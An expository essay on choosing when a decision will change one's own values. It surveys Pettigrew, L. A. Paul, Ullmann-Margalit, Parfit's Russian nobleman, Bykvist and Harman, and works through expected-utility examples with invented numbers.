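# Transformative Experience, Aspiration and Choosing for a Self with Different Values

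## Choices that change the values they are judged by

The problem of choosing for changing selves is how to make a decision that will alter the values of the person making it. People normally choose by asking which option best serves what they value. But having a child, taking up a vocation, converting to a religion or learning to love a kind of music can leave a person valuing different things. She can judge such an option by the values she holds before the choice or by those she would hold afterwards, and the two judgments may conflict. The present self is the person at the time of choosing, and the later self is the same person after the choice has had its effect. Most writers use these phrases as shorthand for one human being at two times, though a few take the idea of becoming someone new rather literally.

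In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Richard Pettigrew (2018) describes struggling for over a decade with whether to adopt a child. At present he would dislike a good deal about being a parent, such as having less time for friends and for what he does outside work. But some of his friends, after becoming parents, came to value time with their child above time with their friends, whom they liked as much as before. If he adopted, his values might change in the same way, and they would then suit a parent's life better than his present values do.

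Many changes in what people like raise no such difficulty. Pettigrew imagines that he enjoys lemon sorbet at the start of each week and dark chocolate ice cream at the end. If a friend offers on Monday to deliver a tub on Friday, he should ask for the chocolate. All week he wants the pleasure of eating something he likes, and only the flavour that gives him that pleasure changes. A constant want is much harder to find in someone who used to put friends first and now puts a child first.

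### Expected utility

Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice in economics and philosophy, uses two kinds of number. A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 (certainty that something is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). A utility is a number for how strongly a person values an outcome. To find an option's expected utility, the person multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by her credence that it will happen if she takes the option, then adds up the results. On this theory, it is irrational to take an option when another has a higher expected utility.

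Pettigrew gives the example of a learner driver deciding whether to practise for a test four weeks away. Some of the numbers here are invented. The driver thinks she has a 0.8 chance of passing if she practises and 0.4 if she does not. Her utilities are 8 for practising and passing, 1 for practising and failing, 10 for passing without practice, and 2 for failing without practice.

Practise: 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 1 = 6.6

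Don't practise: 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2

So she should practise. Now suppose that by the day of the test she will have lost most of her interest in cars, and that her utilities for the four outcomes, in the same order, will be 4, 1, 6 and 5.

Practise: 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.4

Don't practise: 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 5 = 5.4

By these numbers she should stay at home. Her credences are the same in both calculations, but her utility function, the full set of numbers she assigns to outcomes, is different. The formula takes only one utility function, and the theory has no rule for choosing between the one she has on the day she decides and the one she will have on the day of the test. It needs such a rule only when the two functions differ. The problem is worse when the choice itself causes the change, because each option then leads to its own later utility function.

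She cannot settle the question by picking the larger number either. Pettigrew compares utility with temperature. Just as Celsius and Fahrenheit measure temperature equally well, multiplying all of a person's utilities by the same positive number and adding a constant gives an equally good representation of what she values. The present self's 6.6 and the later self's 5.4 therefore can't be compared without a reason for putting them on a common scale.

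Some philosophers would reply that there is no problem here, because a person's present utilities already reflect everything she cares about now, including how much she cares about the values she will have later. Pettigrew took up this objection at the urging of the philosopher Sarah Moss. He concedes it if utilities only summarise which options a person prefers. But he thinks credences and utilities are real states of mind from which preferences between options derive, since people seem to consider what the world is like and what they value before they rank their options. On that view, a person has one set of values now and another later, and must work out how each should affect her decision. Even someone who accepts the objection has to decide how much her later values should count, which is most of the original question.

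### Preferences about preferences

A first-order preference is a preference between outcomes, such as preferring to stay childless rather than have a child. A higher-order preference is a preference about which preferences to have. The simplest kind is a second-order preference, such as wishing that one wanted a child. Harry Frankfurt made the distinction famous in 1971, when he argued that the capacity to want different desires is an essential difference between persons and other creatures. His example, described in lecture notes from Pomona College, is an unwilling addict who wants the drug but also wants not to act on that desire. The addict can meaningfully say that what moves him is "a force other than his own". Frankfurt contrasts him with the "wanton", who may also have conflicting desires but has no preference about which of them prevails.

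A person endorses a preference or value when they approve of it, either through a higher-order preference or on reflection. The unwilling addict does not endorse his desire for the drug. Milder cases are common. Pettigrew describes someone who enjoys reality television and spy novels but would rather enjoy Handel and Virginia Woolf. The same person might dislike his own snobbery and wish he were at peace with his tastes, which would be a third-order preference. Pettigrew thinks preferences above the third order are a little far-fetched.

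A man deciding whether to adopt a child may prefer to remain child-free but wish he preferred being a parent, so that his first-order and second-order preferences conflict.

### Epistemic and personal transformation

L. A. Paul's 2014 book *Transformative Experience* distinguishes two ways an experience can change someone. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches a person what it is like, and she could not have known this without having it. One of Paul's examples is a first taste of durian, a strong-smelling fruit. Crockett (2026) explains in *Transformative Experience* that a newcomer cannot learn from other people's reports ("It smells like dead rats") what durian tastes like or how she will value the taste. Trying it presumably leaves her other values unchanged. An experience is personally transformative if it changes a person's core preferences or values, and so changes,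 in Paul's phrase, "what it is like for you to be you". In the strict sense, a transformative experience is transformative in both ways.

Paul opens the book with an invented case, the chance to become a vampire. No human knows what it is like to be a vampire, and becoming one would presumably change what a person cares about. Marcus Arvan, in the *International Encyclopedia of Ethics* (2020), notes that in Paul's story a person might have overwhelming evidence that those who made the change are happy with it. But those who are happy with it already have a vampire's preferences.

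L. A. Paul's central real-life example is having a first child. Critics doubt that it is so hard to know beforehand what parenthood is like. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Elizabeth Harman argues that someone who has cared for a much younger sibling has at least some evidence of what being a parent is like. Paul replies that such a person may already have had the relevant experience, in which case having a first child would not be transformative for her. So the same kind of event may be transformative for some people but not others.

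Ignorance and a change of values are separate difficulties, though parenthood combines them. A person could know a job thoroughly and still expect it to change her values. According to Arvan, the philosopher R. A. Briggs argues that the trouble with personal transformation comes simply from shifts in preference, which can happen without any transformative experience. Paul holds that ignorance and a change of values together create a further problem about whether a person can choose both rationally and authentically.

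### Aneri, Giang and Cheragh

Three of Pettigrew's invented characters have a good idea of how their values will change, so ignorance plays little part in their choices.

In Pettigrew's example, Aneri has been offered a place on a police training programme and a post as a conservation officer with her local council. She values conformity slightly more than self-direction. The conservation post mostly involves following protocols written by committees, but it leaves some room for self-direction. Police work leaves very little, and with her present values she would find it frustrating. She also knows that people tend to adopt values that fit their jobs, and that police training would probably make her value conformity more. Police work would then fit her new values very slightly better than conservation work would fit her present ones. She has no wish to become more conformist, but she would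 be satisfied with a police officer's values once she had them.

Giang values seriousness in everything, including books, films, career and conversation. He could join in when his friends joke, and would enjoy it, but he thinks it a waste of time. Yet he would like his preference for seriousness to be slightly weaker, leaving room for a little more frivolity, as his friend Gail does, and he feels sure that spending more time with her would change him in this way. If he does so, his first-order preferences will change, and his second-order preferences already favour the change.

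Cheragh has been planning a novel for five years. Writing it would raise her literary standards, and the finished book would meet her current standards but not the higher ones. If she writes it, she will wish she hadn't. If she doesn't, her standards will stay the same, and she will wish she had written it because she will know it would have met them. *Prudence for Changing Selves* (Krister Bykvist, 2006) describes a case with the same structure, in which a person will prefer being unmarried if they marry and being married if they stay single.

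A rule such as "do what you will be glad to have done" gives different results in the three cases. By this rule, Giang should see more of Gail, assuming he likes the result as much as he expects to. It rules out both of Cheragh's options, because she will regret either one. It allows Aneri to take either job, because she would be content with police work as a police officer, and as a conservation officer she would keep the values that suit conservation.

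### When each self approves of its own values

Endorsement seems the natural way to decide between two sets of values, and it works for Giang because his second-order preferences favour one set before he has acquired it. It works less well when a change in values also changes which values a person approves of. In *Big Decisions*, Edna Ullmann-Margalit (2006) reports hearing of a man who hesitated to have children because he did not want to become boring, as his friends had after having theirs. He eventually had a child, became boring in the way he had feared, and was happy. Before the child, as "Old Person", he preferred not to have the preferences of "New Person". Afterwards he had those preferences and seems to have approved of having them. Ullmann-Margalit responds to the question of whether he chose rightly with more questions: "Who is asking? Who is answering, and on whose behalf?"

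Pettigrew generalizes the point. Someone may prefer to be child-free and endorse that preference, then become a parent, prefer being a parent and endorse that. Each self endorses its own values, so a person who asks which values she endorses gets a different answer before and after the change. Appealing to her preferences about her second-order preferences helps only if those have stayed the same, and they may have changed too. Pettigrew warns that this could become an infinite regress. He says that higher-order preferences often change along with first-order ones, but he supports this with imagined people rather than measurements. His argument requires only that some people change in this way, as the man in Ullmann-Margalit's story did, if she heard it right.

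The symmetry matters because there are reasons to count both selves. A person who would accept any change in her values, so long as the new ones were easier to satisfy, hardly seems to hold her present values at all. Yet a person who judges every possible change by her present values alone may never escape them, however narrow they are. Pettigrew takes these to be the two considerations that make such choices difficult, and in Aneri's case they conflict, with almost nothing else to decide between them.

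### How the literature arose

Philosophers recognized this difficulty well before anyone spoke of transformative experience. In *Prudence* (1980), Phillip Bricker noted that an account of the prudent life needs an account of what the person takes to be good, and that what she takes to be good at one time may conflict radically with what she takes to be good at another. He cited Thomas Nagel's *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) and an unpublished 1977 manuscript by Derek Parfit.

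The best-known early treatment is in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian with socialist ideals stands to inherit a fortune and fears that wealth will make him lose those ideals. He tells his wife that if he loses them, "I want you to think that I cease to exist". He sees the wealthy man he may become as a stranger, and he wants his wife to side with his younger self. Unlike Aneri's, his values would change because of an inheritance and the passing of years rather than because of what he chose.

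Ullmann-Margalit wrote about choices of that second sort at about the same time, in an essay for the 1984/85 yearbook of the Wissenschaftskolleg, a research institute in Berlin. The essay, *Opting*, compares decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized cases but runs into trouble at the extremes. Very small decisions are between options a person has no reason to tell apart, such as identical sweets in a bowl. She calls the very big ones opting. A person who opts changes her own core beliefs and utilities, cannot go back, knows both things as she decides, and afterwards keeps measuring her life against the option she rejected. One of her examples is King Edward VIII, who gave up the throne for the woman he loved. She concluded that the usual notion of rational choice does not cover such decisions. "Big Decisions" brought the argument to a wider readership in 2006, the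 year of Bykvist's paper.

Paul's book followed in 2014 and drew psychologists as well as philosophers to the subject. Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) examined people who work, often for years, to acquire a value they only partly grasp so far, such as a student trying to learn to love music. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), whose title echoes Bykvist's, Pettigrew proposed that a person should weight the values of her various selves and combine them.

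These writers disagree even about what sort of answer to look for. Some accept that the present self and the later self have competing claims and try to rank or combine them. Paul looks for a reason to choose that does not depend on knowing which outcome will be better, and Callard doubts that a person who is learning to value something is choosing between two finished sets of values. But all of them need to be able to tell Aneri, before she signs either contract, whose first-order and higher-order preferences should guide her choice.

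## Deciding by the present self's values and its wishes about them

Aneri could decide by the values she has now. She is the one choosing between the two contracts, and the conformist police officer she might become will exist only if she takes the police job. If that officer's values are to count in the decision, Aneri has to give them weight, and she will do so because of something she cares about today.

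Deciding by present values need not mean neglecting the later self, because most people care now whether they will be content later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Aneri considers two jobs in themselves and gives conservation work a utility of 6 and police work 3. She also cares that she would be happy as a police officer, so she raises police work to 5, but she still prefers conservation. If she cared more about her later contentment, she might raise police work to 7 and join the police. Either way she uses only her present utilities, which include her present desire for her later self to be satisfied.

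One of Pettigrew's cases favours the present self. Fernando's pension scheme offers to give 10% of his pension to effective charities once he retires, and he can't reverse the choice if he opts in. He would like to opt in, but he knows that by retirement he will prefer to give the money to his children. Pettigrew's intuition is that Fernando should go by his current opinions, even if a person's values are opinions about what is objectively valuable. He compares someone who has just eaten magic mushrooms and knows that in ten minutes he will feel very sure he is floating in outer space, which gives him no reason to believe now that he is. People have reason to defer to their later beliefs when they expect to be better informed by then, and nothing in Fernando's story suggests that retirement will teach him anything about charity.

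### Moss's challenge

Sarah Moss uses this line of thought to deny that there is any problem. She objects that a person's present utilities already include concern for the person's later values. If she is right, Aneri needs no further rule.

Whether that is right depends on what a utility is. Constructivists take a person's preferences between options as basic and derive utilities from them. If the preferences meet certain conditions, a representation theorem proves that some set of credences and utilities would produce exactly that ranking by expected utility. The utilities are then a way of writing down the ranking. Aneri's concern for the officer's contentment has already affected how she ranks the jobs, so her utilities reflect it, and Pettigrew therefore concedes the point to constructivists.

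Pettigrew is a realist, who takes the states of mind to come before the ranking, partly because of the order in which people change their minds. Someone who hears a forecast of rain first thinks rain more likely and then prefers to take an umbrella. The constructivist account gets this order backwards, because it has the preference change first and the belief follow from it. Pettigrew calls the utilities Aneri has now, and those she would have as an officer, her local utilities. The utilities she should choose by are her decision-making utilities, and how they should depend on the local ones is an open question. In the example above, the 3 is a local utility and the 5 is a decision-making utility.

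If realism is true, Moss can't settle the question by definition, but it doesn't follow that anyone other than the present self should answer it. A realist could agree that Aneri has local utilities now and would have others later, and add that she also has a real attitude now about how much the later ones should count, which raises police work from 3 to 5. The remaining disagreement is over whether that attitude could be mistaken. If it is final, Aneri makes no mistake even if she cares nothing for her later self and leaves police work at 3. Anyone who thinks she does make one needs a reason that doesn't come from her present attitudes. Pettigrew proposes averaging the utilities of past, present and later selves, which raises the same question about the weights. He thinks these may depend on how close a self's values are to the present ones.

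### Opting, converting and drifting

A present self can use her authority only if she knows that she is making a choice and that it will change her. Ullmann-Margalit's opter knows both. The convert knows that her life is about to change but feels that she has no alternative, and afterwards she typically regards her former life as wrong or wicked. Ullmann-Margalit suspects that Tolstoy, who went to live among peasants, and the Apostles were converts in this sense. She thinks a change of religion could also be an ordinary decision, as when Heinrich Heine and Gustav Mahler became Christians to remove an obstacle to their careers.

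A drifter knows that he is making decisions but does not realize that any of them is big. Ullmann-Margalit cites a 1977 book by the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann, who wrote that small commitments can lock a person into a career or a marriage "without his ever having made a definite decision about it". They also reported a study indicating that lawbreakers often enter a life of crime this way.

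Drifting is awkward for the view that the present self should decide. A drifter may consult his present values at every step and choose rightly by them. But his values change a little each time, so he can end up in a life he would have refused at the start, without ever having approved of where he was heading.

The opter at least sees what is coming, though not in much detail. Ullmann-Margalit uses the term "rationality base" for the beliefs and desires by which a person judges what it is rational to do. An opter must decide "from within the prison of his present rationality base". His general principles, such as maximizing expected utility, may survive the change, but he will assign different probabilities and utilities, and by a different method. Someone who learns an ordinary fact can work out how the rest of her beliefs should shift. Ullmann-Margalit thinks nobody can do this for a big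 decision, because the change is more like a picture suddenly looking like something else.

If she is right, Aneri has no basis for the 5. She can care now about her later contentment, but she can't tell what would make her content or how content it would make her. Moss could reply that this is only uncertainty, which expected utility theory routinely handles. The reply works for Aneri, whose new values Pettigrew specifies, but less well for someone who cannot list the values she might come to have.

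Ullmann-Margalit (2006), as quoted in Ben-Menahem's *Changing one's mind* (2020), went further. She called opting "a gamble on one's future self as a transformed assessor" and argued that the most fundamental choices cannot rest on reasons at all. In her view, reasons work only within a framework, just as a mathematician can prove theorems from axioms but can't prove the axioms that way. Ben-Menahem agrees that people often make big decisions with little reasoning but denies that they have to. She argues that a person's beliefs and norms are not a system with fixed axioms, and that people find fault with their norms when they dislike the results, much as scientists give up a theory that keeps failing tests. Mathematicians working within Euclid's geometry doubted his parallel postulate for centuries before some of them built geometries without it. On this view, a present self can criticize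 and improve her values without waiting for a later self to do it. She still has to judge the results by some standard she already holds, and Ben-Menahem grants that disliking them is itself a value judgment.

Ullmann-Margalit advises cutting a big decision into small, reversible steps. A woman unsure about marrying a man could live with him for a while. An academic with an offer from a country he has never visited could teach there for a term, then for a year with his family. This is sensible, but the trial may change the person who is judging it. After a year together, the woman may want different things from a marriage than she did at the start. Unlike someone who drifts into marriage, she knows what the steps are for, and she could write down at the start what would make her stop.

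### Two rules for second-order preferences

So far the present self has consulted only what she wants, but she may also have wishes about what to want. In *Big Decisions*, Ullmann-Margalit supposes that second-order preferences are crucial to understanding the man who feared that having a child would make him boring, but she doesn't say whose second-order preferences should prevail. Pettigrew reads her as proposing something close to what he calls the Utility of Utility Solution, on which a person defers to her higher-order preferences.

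He gives two versions. Both use second-order utility, a number for how strongly a person values having a particular set of first-order utilities. On the simple rule, she chooses the option that will give her the first-order utilities she would most like to have. On the weighted rule, which he thinks is perhaps better, she multiplies each first-order utility function she could have by her second-order utility for having it, adds up the results, and uses the total to choose.

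The case of Giang, who values seriousness but would like to be slightly more like his frivolous friend Gail, shows how the present self's values and its wishes about them work. The numbers here are invented, on the assumption that Giang's utilities before and after the change are on a common scale.

| Giang's possible values | Utility of more time with Gail | Utility of life as it is | Second-order utility of having these values |
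|---|---|---|---|
| His present, serious values | 4 | 9 | 2 |
| Values like Gail's | 8 | 5 | 8 |

By the simple rule he compares only the last column. More time with Gail will give him values like hers, which he rates at 8, while carrying on as he is will leave him with values he rates at 2. So he should see more of her. The weighted rule uses the whole table:

More time with Gail: 2 × 4 + 8 × 8 = 72

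Life as it is: 2 × 9 + 8 × 5 = 58

Again, he should see more of her. Now suppose that Gail is about to move abroad, so Giang would acquire her taste for joking but have nobody to joke with. Judged by values like hers, that life would score 3 instead of 8. The simple rule still favours seeing her, because it ignores how well his life will go by the values he acquires. By the weighted rule, seeing her scores 2 × 4 + 8 × 3 = 32 against 58, so he should carry on as he is. This supports the weighted rule, since a person who wants to want something usually also hopes to get it.

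The weighted rule has its own defect, because adding a constant to every utility can change its recommendation when it should make no difference. If 20 is added to both of Giang's second-order utilities, they become 22 and 28, and he still prefers Gail's values to his own by the same margin. But more time with Gail now scores 22 × 4 + 28 × 8 = 312 and life as it is scores 22 × 9 + 28 × 5 = 338, so the rule implies that he should avoid her. To use this rule, he would have to know which values deserve zero weight, and expected utility theory does not define a zero point for utility.

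Economists have tried to define second-order preferences more exactly. Ji (2025), in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing*, defines them by how a person prefers to behave. Someone wishes to prefer x to y if she values willingly giving up y for x more than giving up x for y. By this definition, Giang's wish means that he values giving up an evening of serious talk for an evening of jokes more than the reverse. From axioms about such preferences, Ji derives a unique ideal preference over outcomes for each person. This would help to establish what Giang wishes he wanted, but he would still need a reason to let that wish overrule what he does want.

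### Why should the higher preference win?

Pettigrew mainly objects that second-order preferences often change in step with first-order ones, as a new parent's may. They can also change in the opposite direction. Someone might now prefer to be child-free and wish he preferred parenthood, but as a parent prefer parenthood and wish he still preferred to be child-free. Suppose Giang is like this, and would admire his old seriousness once he became as frivolous as Gail. By the simple rule, he should seek her out now, avoid her next year, and then seek her out again.

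Appealing to his third-order preferences starts the regress that Pettigrew warns about. In practice the regress would be short, because most people would run out of higher-order preferences before they reached an answer.

In his 1971 paper, Frankfurt saw the threat of a regress and replied that a person can end it by identifying decisively with one of her desires, which leaves her no further question to settle at a higher level. This is a reasonable answer for the unwilling addict, who has to decide today which of his desires he endorses. It doesn't help the man who was afraid of becoming boring, because he could have been decisively against the change before having the child and just as decisively happy with it afterwards. Agnes Callard also doubts that identification can settle the matter for someone who is still learning to hold a value.

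Pettigrew's other objection is that a higher-order preference has no special priority over the preferences it is about, even when it stays constant. He gives the analogy of a man who believes that the temperature is below 15°C but disbelieves that it is below 30°C. The man has to change something, but he could give up either attitude or adjust both. Similarly, someone who enjoys spy novels and wishes he enjoyed Virginia Woolf could work on his taste or drop the wish.

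The comparison is imperfect, because the two attitudes to the temperature can't both be right, whereas someone can enjoy spy novels and wish he didn't without contradicting himself. A defender of second-order preferences could say that this case has no inconsistency to repair. But then the wish is just one more thing the reader wants. He can weigh it against the pleasure of the novels, and he needs no rule that puts it first.

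A better defence is that people form second-order preferences by reflecting, so these are more considered than the desires they judge. Pettigrew agrees that reflection can help someone whose preferences run in a circle, so that she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, because she may notice the circle and correct it. But if her preferences are already rational, he asks by what standard reflection would improve them, since her old and new values may give different answers. Some second-order preferences also involve very little reflection. A man whose father taught him that tenderness is weakness may wish he cared less about his children. The simple rule implies that he should try to become colder, but most people would hope that he fails. Other apparent wishes are only beliefs about what is respectable. A man who says he wishes he enjoyed Handel may mean only that Handel is a respectable thing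 to enjoy.

Giang should still see more of Gail. His present second-order preference favours it, as would his later first-order preference and, presumably, his later second-order one. Only his present taste for seriousness counts against it. When all but one of a person's attitudes agree, he can follow the majority without deciding that one kind of attitude outranks another.

### The Russian nobleman

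In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a young Russian who intends to give the estates he will inherit to the peasants, but does not trust his later self to agree. He signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise not to consent, even if he later asks her to. By middle age he has lost his ideals, and he asks her to consent.

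Parfit thinks the wife might plausibly regard herself as still bound by the promise, even though a person can normally release someone from a promise made to him. If a smoker makes a friend promise never to give him cigarettes, the friend can ignore his begging because addiction clouds his judgment, but the middle-aged Russian is thinking clearly. It is also not enough that the promise anticipated his request. If a general orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later contrary order, and then orders them to retreat, they should retreat. So the wife can think her husband is unable to release her only if she thinks that, in some sense, she did not make the promise to him. She thinks she made it to the young man she loved and married, and she sees the man now asking as his later self. To her, the promise is like one made to someone who has died.

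Parfit can speak in this way because he thinks that personal identity consists in psychological connections, which can be stronger or weaker. He admits that there are no fixed criteria for when a new self begins, and that people may use the idea insincerely, like a man who robs a bank in the morning and later that day blames his past self.

Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, argues that the same reasoning undermines the document. If the two men are so different that the older can't release the wife from her promise to the younger, then the younger can't give away land the older will inherit. The wife will also have changed over twenty years, so her commitment will be weaker. Her husband has lost his socialism but still has many of his memories, traits and projects, so he should keep some of his right to release her. Beck relies on the principle that one self can't bind another by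 a promise, while Parfit says only that an objection of this kind "has some force". Even so, anyone who appeals to successive selves to defend the young man's wishes has to explain how he can give away the older man's land.

Christine Korsgaard rejects the idea that the two men could be separate agents in the way the wife's view requires. Her *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989) argues that people regard themselves as unified agents for practical reasons, without needing a metaphysical theory. One reason is that a person with conflicting motives still has to do one thing or another. The young Russian's plan supports her argument. He arranges what will happen to an estate he won't own for years, which he can do only if he thinks of the later owner as himself. He can't easily then say that the later owner will be someone else whenever they disagree.

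Our judgment of this story depends a lot on what the young man's ideals are. Suppose instead that he despises the peasants and signs a document leaving the land to a league that wants to restore serfdom. His wife makes the same promise. In middle age he is ashamed of himself and wants to give the land to the peasants. As in Parfit's version, he regarded his early ideals as essential to him and saw the man who would lose them as corrupted, and his wife loved him as he was. Few people would want her to refuse him. If she should give way here but hold firm in Parfit's version, the reason must be that one set of ideals is better, or that one change came from learning something and the other from getting rich. The earlier self's authority over the later one can't explain the difference.

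Letting the present self decide does not favour the young man either, because in middle age the present self is the older man. Anyone who gives away a fortune at twenty-five leaves his later self without it, and nobody thinks that makes the gift invalid. But the Russian gives away something he doesn't have yet, and he arranges in advance for his wife to ignore what he wants once he has it. Fernando does something similar on a smaller scale when he commits a tenth of a pension that he will later want for his children.

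With the document alone, the Russian's wife could have refused her consent if she thought money had corrupted him, and given it if she thought he had learned something. By making her promise to refuse whatever happened, he gave up that protection against his own mistakes.

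## Deferring to the self who will live with the choice

Whatever the young Russian promised, his older self has to live without the estate. Aneri's present self will sign the contract, but her later self will have to do the job, whether as a police officer or a conservation officer. It seems high-handed to arrange someone's daily life by values she will no longer hold, even if her younger self is the one arranging it.

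One reason to defer to the later self is that she will lead the life, so perhaps it should go well by her standards. Another is that she may have learned something about what is worth wanting. The first reason can apply without the second. A man who becomes a traffic warden and comes to love issuing parking tickets will lead that life, but he has not necessarily learned anything about the worth of parking tickets.

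The idea that a person's future reasons count now is awkward for subjectivism, the view that people's reasons come from their desires. Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, reports Parfit's charge that subjectivists cannot account for it. Shemmer thinks Parfit is only partly right about people's intuitions, but agrees that future reasons sometimes have authority in present deliberation. Some subjectivists reply that only current desires are fundamental sources of reasons, which would leave the decision to Aneri's present self.

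### How a life feels to the person leading it

In Bykvist's marriage case, the later self has feelings about both the married and the unmarried life but leads only one of them. Whichever she chooses, she will wish she had chosen the other. If she marries, her regret will come from having adopted perfectionist ideas about marriage.

| | Her utility for married life | Her utility for single life |
|---|---|---|
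| If she marries | 6 | 8 |
| If she stays single | 5 | 3 |

In each row, the life she didn't choose scores higher, so she will not be happy with either choice. Bykvist argues that what a person prudentially ought to do depends on how she would feel about each life while leading it, and that how she would have felt about a life she never led is irrelevant. On this view, only two of the four numbers matter, the 6 she would give married life as a wife and the 3 she would give single life as a single woman. If the two numbers are on a common scale, she should marry.

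A case from Pettigrew makes it seem less odd to ignore a preference that she is certain to have. A laboratory cafeteria offers him two menus, each with a pill as the starter. The first pill makes him love lemon sorbet, and love dark chocolate ice cream even more, and the dessert is lemon sorbet. The second makes him hate lemon sorbet, and hate chocolate ice cream slightly less, and the dessert is chocolate ice cream. Whichever menu he picks, he will prefer chocolate to lemon. But he will love the lemon sorbet on the first menu and hate the chocolate on the second, so he should obviously choose the first.

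The married woman's wish to be single can still matter. If it spoils her evenings, it makes married life worse for her, and the 6 should already reflect that. But Bykvist excludes the 8, which is her opinion of evenings she will never spend.

Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (2007) returns to the marriage case and also discusses someone who, if he chooses to live in Sweden as a fiddler, will come to prefer that life to being an academic philosopher in Oxford. Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden call a choice self-reinforcing if making it leads the person to think it was best, and self-frustrating if making it leads her to think it was worst. Pettigrew thinks neither kind poses a special problem, for much the same reason as Bykvist. Cheragh will regret her decision about the novel either way, but she can ignore what each regret implies about the other life. She still has to work out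 how satisfied she would be as an exacting novelist and as an easily pleased non-novelist.

Bykvist's question is about prudence, or what is good for the person herself. Aneri might have other reasons to refuse police work, such as a belief that conformist officers treat the public badly. Even within prudence, it is hard to give her present values any weight. If only the feelings of the person leading a life count, her present dislike of conformity doesn't, because she isn't leading either life when she decides. Prudence then favors police work, since she would be slightly more content as a police officer.

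### Values that only seem to change

Briggs attributes the problem to shifts in preference, so it would disappear if preferences never really shifted. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker defended a view of this kind in 1977. According to Pettigrew, economists usually explain addiction and the effects of advertising by changes in what people value, but Stigler and Becker tried to explain them with stable tastes.

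Pettigrew calls the general view the Unchanging Utility Solution, and he thinks it is right about his choice of ice cream for Friday. A week with lemon sorbet on Monday and dark chocolate on Friday gives him more pleasure than a week with the same two tubs in reverse order, so he can assign it a higher utility without having changed what he values. Similarly, if £10 is worth more than $10 on Monday but less on Friday, someone who wants pounds on Monday and dollars on Friday has wanted purchasing power all week. Pettigrew's brother didn't want to learn to like broccoli because he would then end up eating it, and he hated it. The view also explains what was wrong with that reason.

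In another of Pettigrew's examples, Erik can pay an extra £50 into his pension this month in return for a trip to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety. He would love the trip now but probably won't at ninety. He should turn it down, because the point of the trip is to give pleasure to his ninety-year-old self, who will be the one taking it.

Pettigrew values pleasure throughout the week, but it is harder to say what Aneri values throughout her career. His best suggestion is that she always values getting what she endorses at the time. Each moment of a possible life then scores according to how well her situation matches what she endorses at that moment, and the life's utility is the total. As under Bykvist's rule, each self's opinion counts only about the time she is living through. Pettigrew calls this approach "admirably democratic" among the selves.

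He objects that it puts too much weight on satisfying preferences in the moment. Cheragh's friend Chinara is also thinking of writing a novel. While she writes, she will care a great deal about having written a book and very little about the process or half-finished manuscripts. Once she has finished, she will stop caring about having written one. So she will never have what she wants while she wants it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of three years of writing scores 0 and each of three years of gardening, which she mildly likes, scores 1. By this method she should take up gardening. But it is not irrational to work for years towards something one values, even if one expects to value it less by the end, or to die before it is complete.

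A defender could let each self score the whole life instead of only her own moment. Chinara's three writing selves would then give high marks to a life that contains a finished novel. Pettigrew has no objection to this version, since it is a special case of his own averaging proposal. But a defender who adopts it gives up the claim that values never change, because Chinara's later selves would score the same life lower.

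The moment-by-moment version also makes it too easy to justify a change in values. It requires Aneri to join the police even if the job would change her beyond recognition, as long as it suited the person she became slightly better. It also implies that she should look beyond these two jobs for whatever occupation would make her easiest to please. These implications might be acceptable if contentment were all she wanted and she valued self-direction only as a way of getting it, as may be true of some people. But Aneri expects to be content as a conformist and still doesn't want to become one, so this doesn't seem to be true of her.

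### "I'll be glad I did it"

People are more likely to defer to a later self by thinking that they will be glad they did something than by adding up a lifetime moment by moment. Elizabeth Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, begins with an evening when she was deciding between working on a paper and going to a film. She realized that if she worked, she would be glad of it the next day, and concluded that she should work. By being glad, she means preferring what happened to what would have happened otherwise, rather than feeling happy.

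Harman sets aside cases in which the gladness would be unreasonable or would rest on misleading evidence, such as taking a drug that makes a person happy with choices that are harming her. The reasoning can go wrong even without such distortions. A fourteen-year-old knows that if she conceives now, she will love the child and won't wish she had waited, so by this reasoning she should conceive now. But if she waits and has a different child in her twenties, she will love that child and be glad she waited, so by the same reasoning she should also wait, and she can't be required to do both.

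Harman also rejects the weaker claim that the girl's later gladness shows each choice to be reasonable. Her life will go so much better if she waits that conceiving now would be unreasonable, and an ordinary fourteen-year-old can see this. Asking which choice would make a person more glad doesn't help either, because the stronger gladness can favour the worse choice. Harman describes Mary, who has four children and a career and can barely make ends meet. A fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off. If Mary has one, the thought of that child not existing will be unbearable to her. If she doesn't, she will be glad in the milder way that people are glad of sensible decisions.

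Harman thinks the trouble is that what it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom one loves. The woman who conceived at fourteen can admit at thirty that waiting would have been better and still reasonably prefer that her child exists, because she loves the child. At fourteen she has no child to love, so she doesn't yet have that reason, and she can't justify conceiving by appealing to the preference she would later have.

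Harman's most contested example concerns parents deciding whether their deaf baby should have a cochlear implant, a surgically fitted device that would let him hear speech. If they refuse, he will probably grow into a happy adult shaped by deafness and deaf culture, and they will love him as he is and be glad they refused. Harman thinks they should still choose the implant, because in her view deafness closes off important possibilities and its distinctive benefits don't make up for them. She acknowledges that this is controversial, but her objection to refusing on the grounds that they will be glad they did doesn't depend on it. She argues that their later love for a particular deaf adult can't justify a preference now, when nobody knows that adult. She also responds to advocates who see the implant as an insult to deaf people, saying that people can value deaf adults as they are and still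 choose an implant for a baby.

Harman accepts the reasoning in part. Being glad of a choice is usually a sign that it was the better one, as with the evening's work on her paper. In such cases, expecting to be glad is good evidence about what to do, though the gladness doesn't make the choice right. The evidence fails when the person knows that her gladness would come from love for someone, or from being unable to identify with the person she would otherwise have been. Harman thinks the second applies to a person considering the Army Reserves. The army would make her tougher and more respectful of authority, and also make her value being that way.

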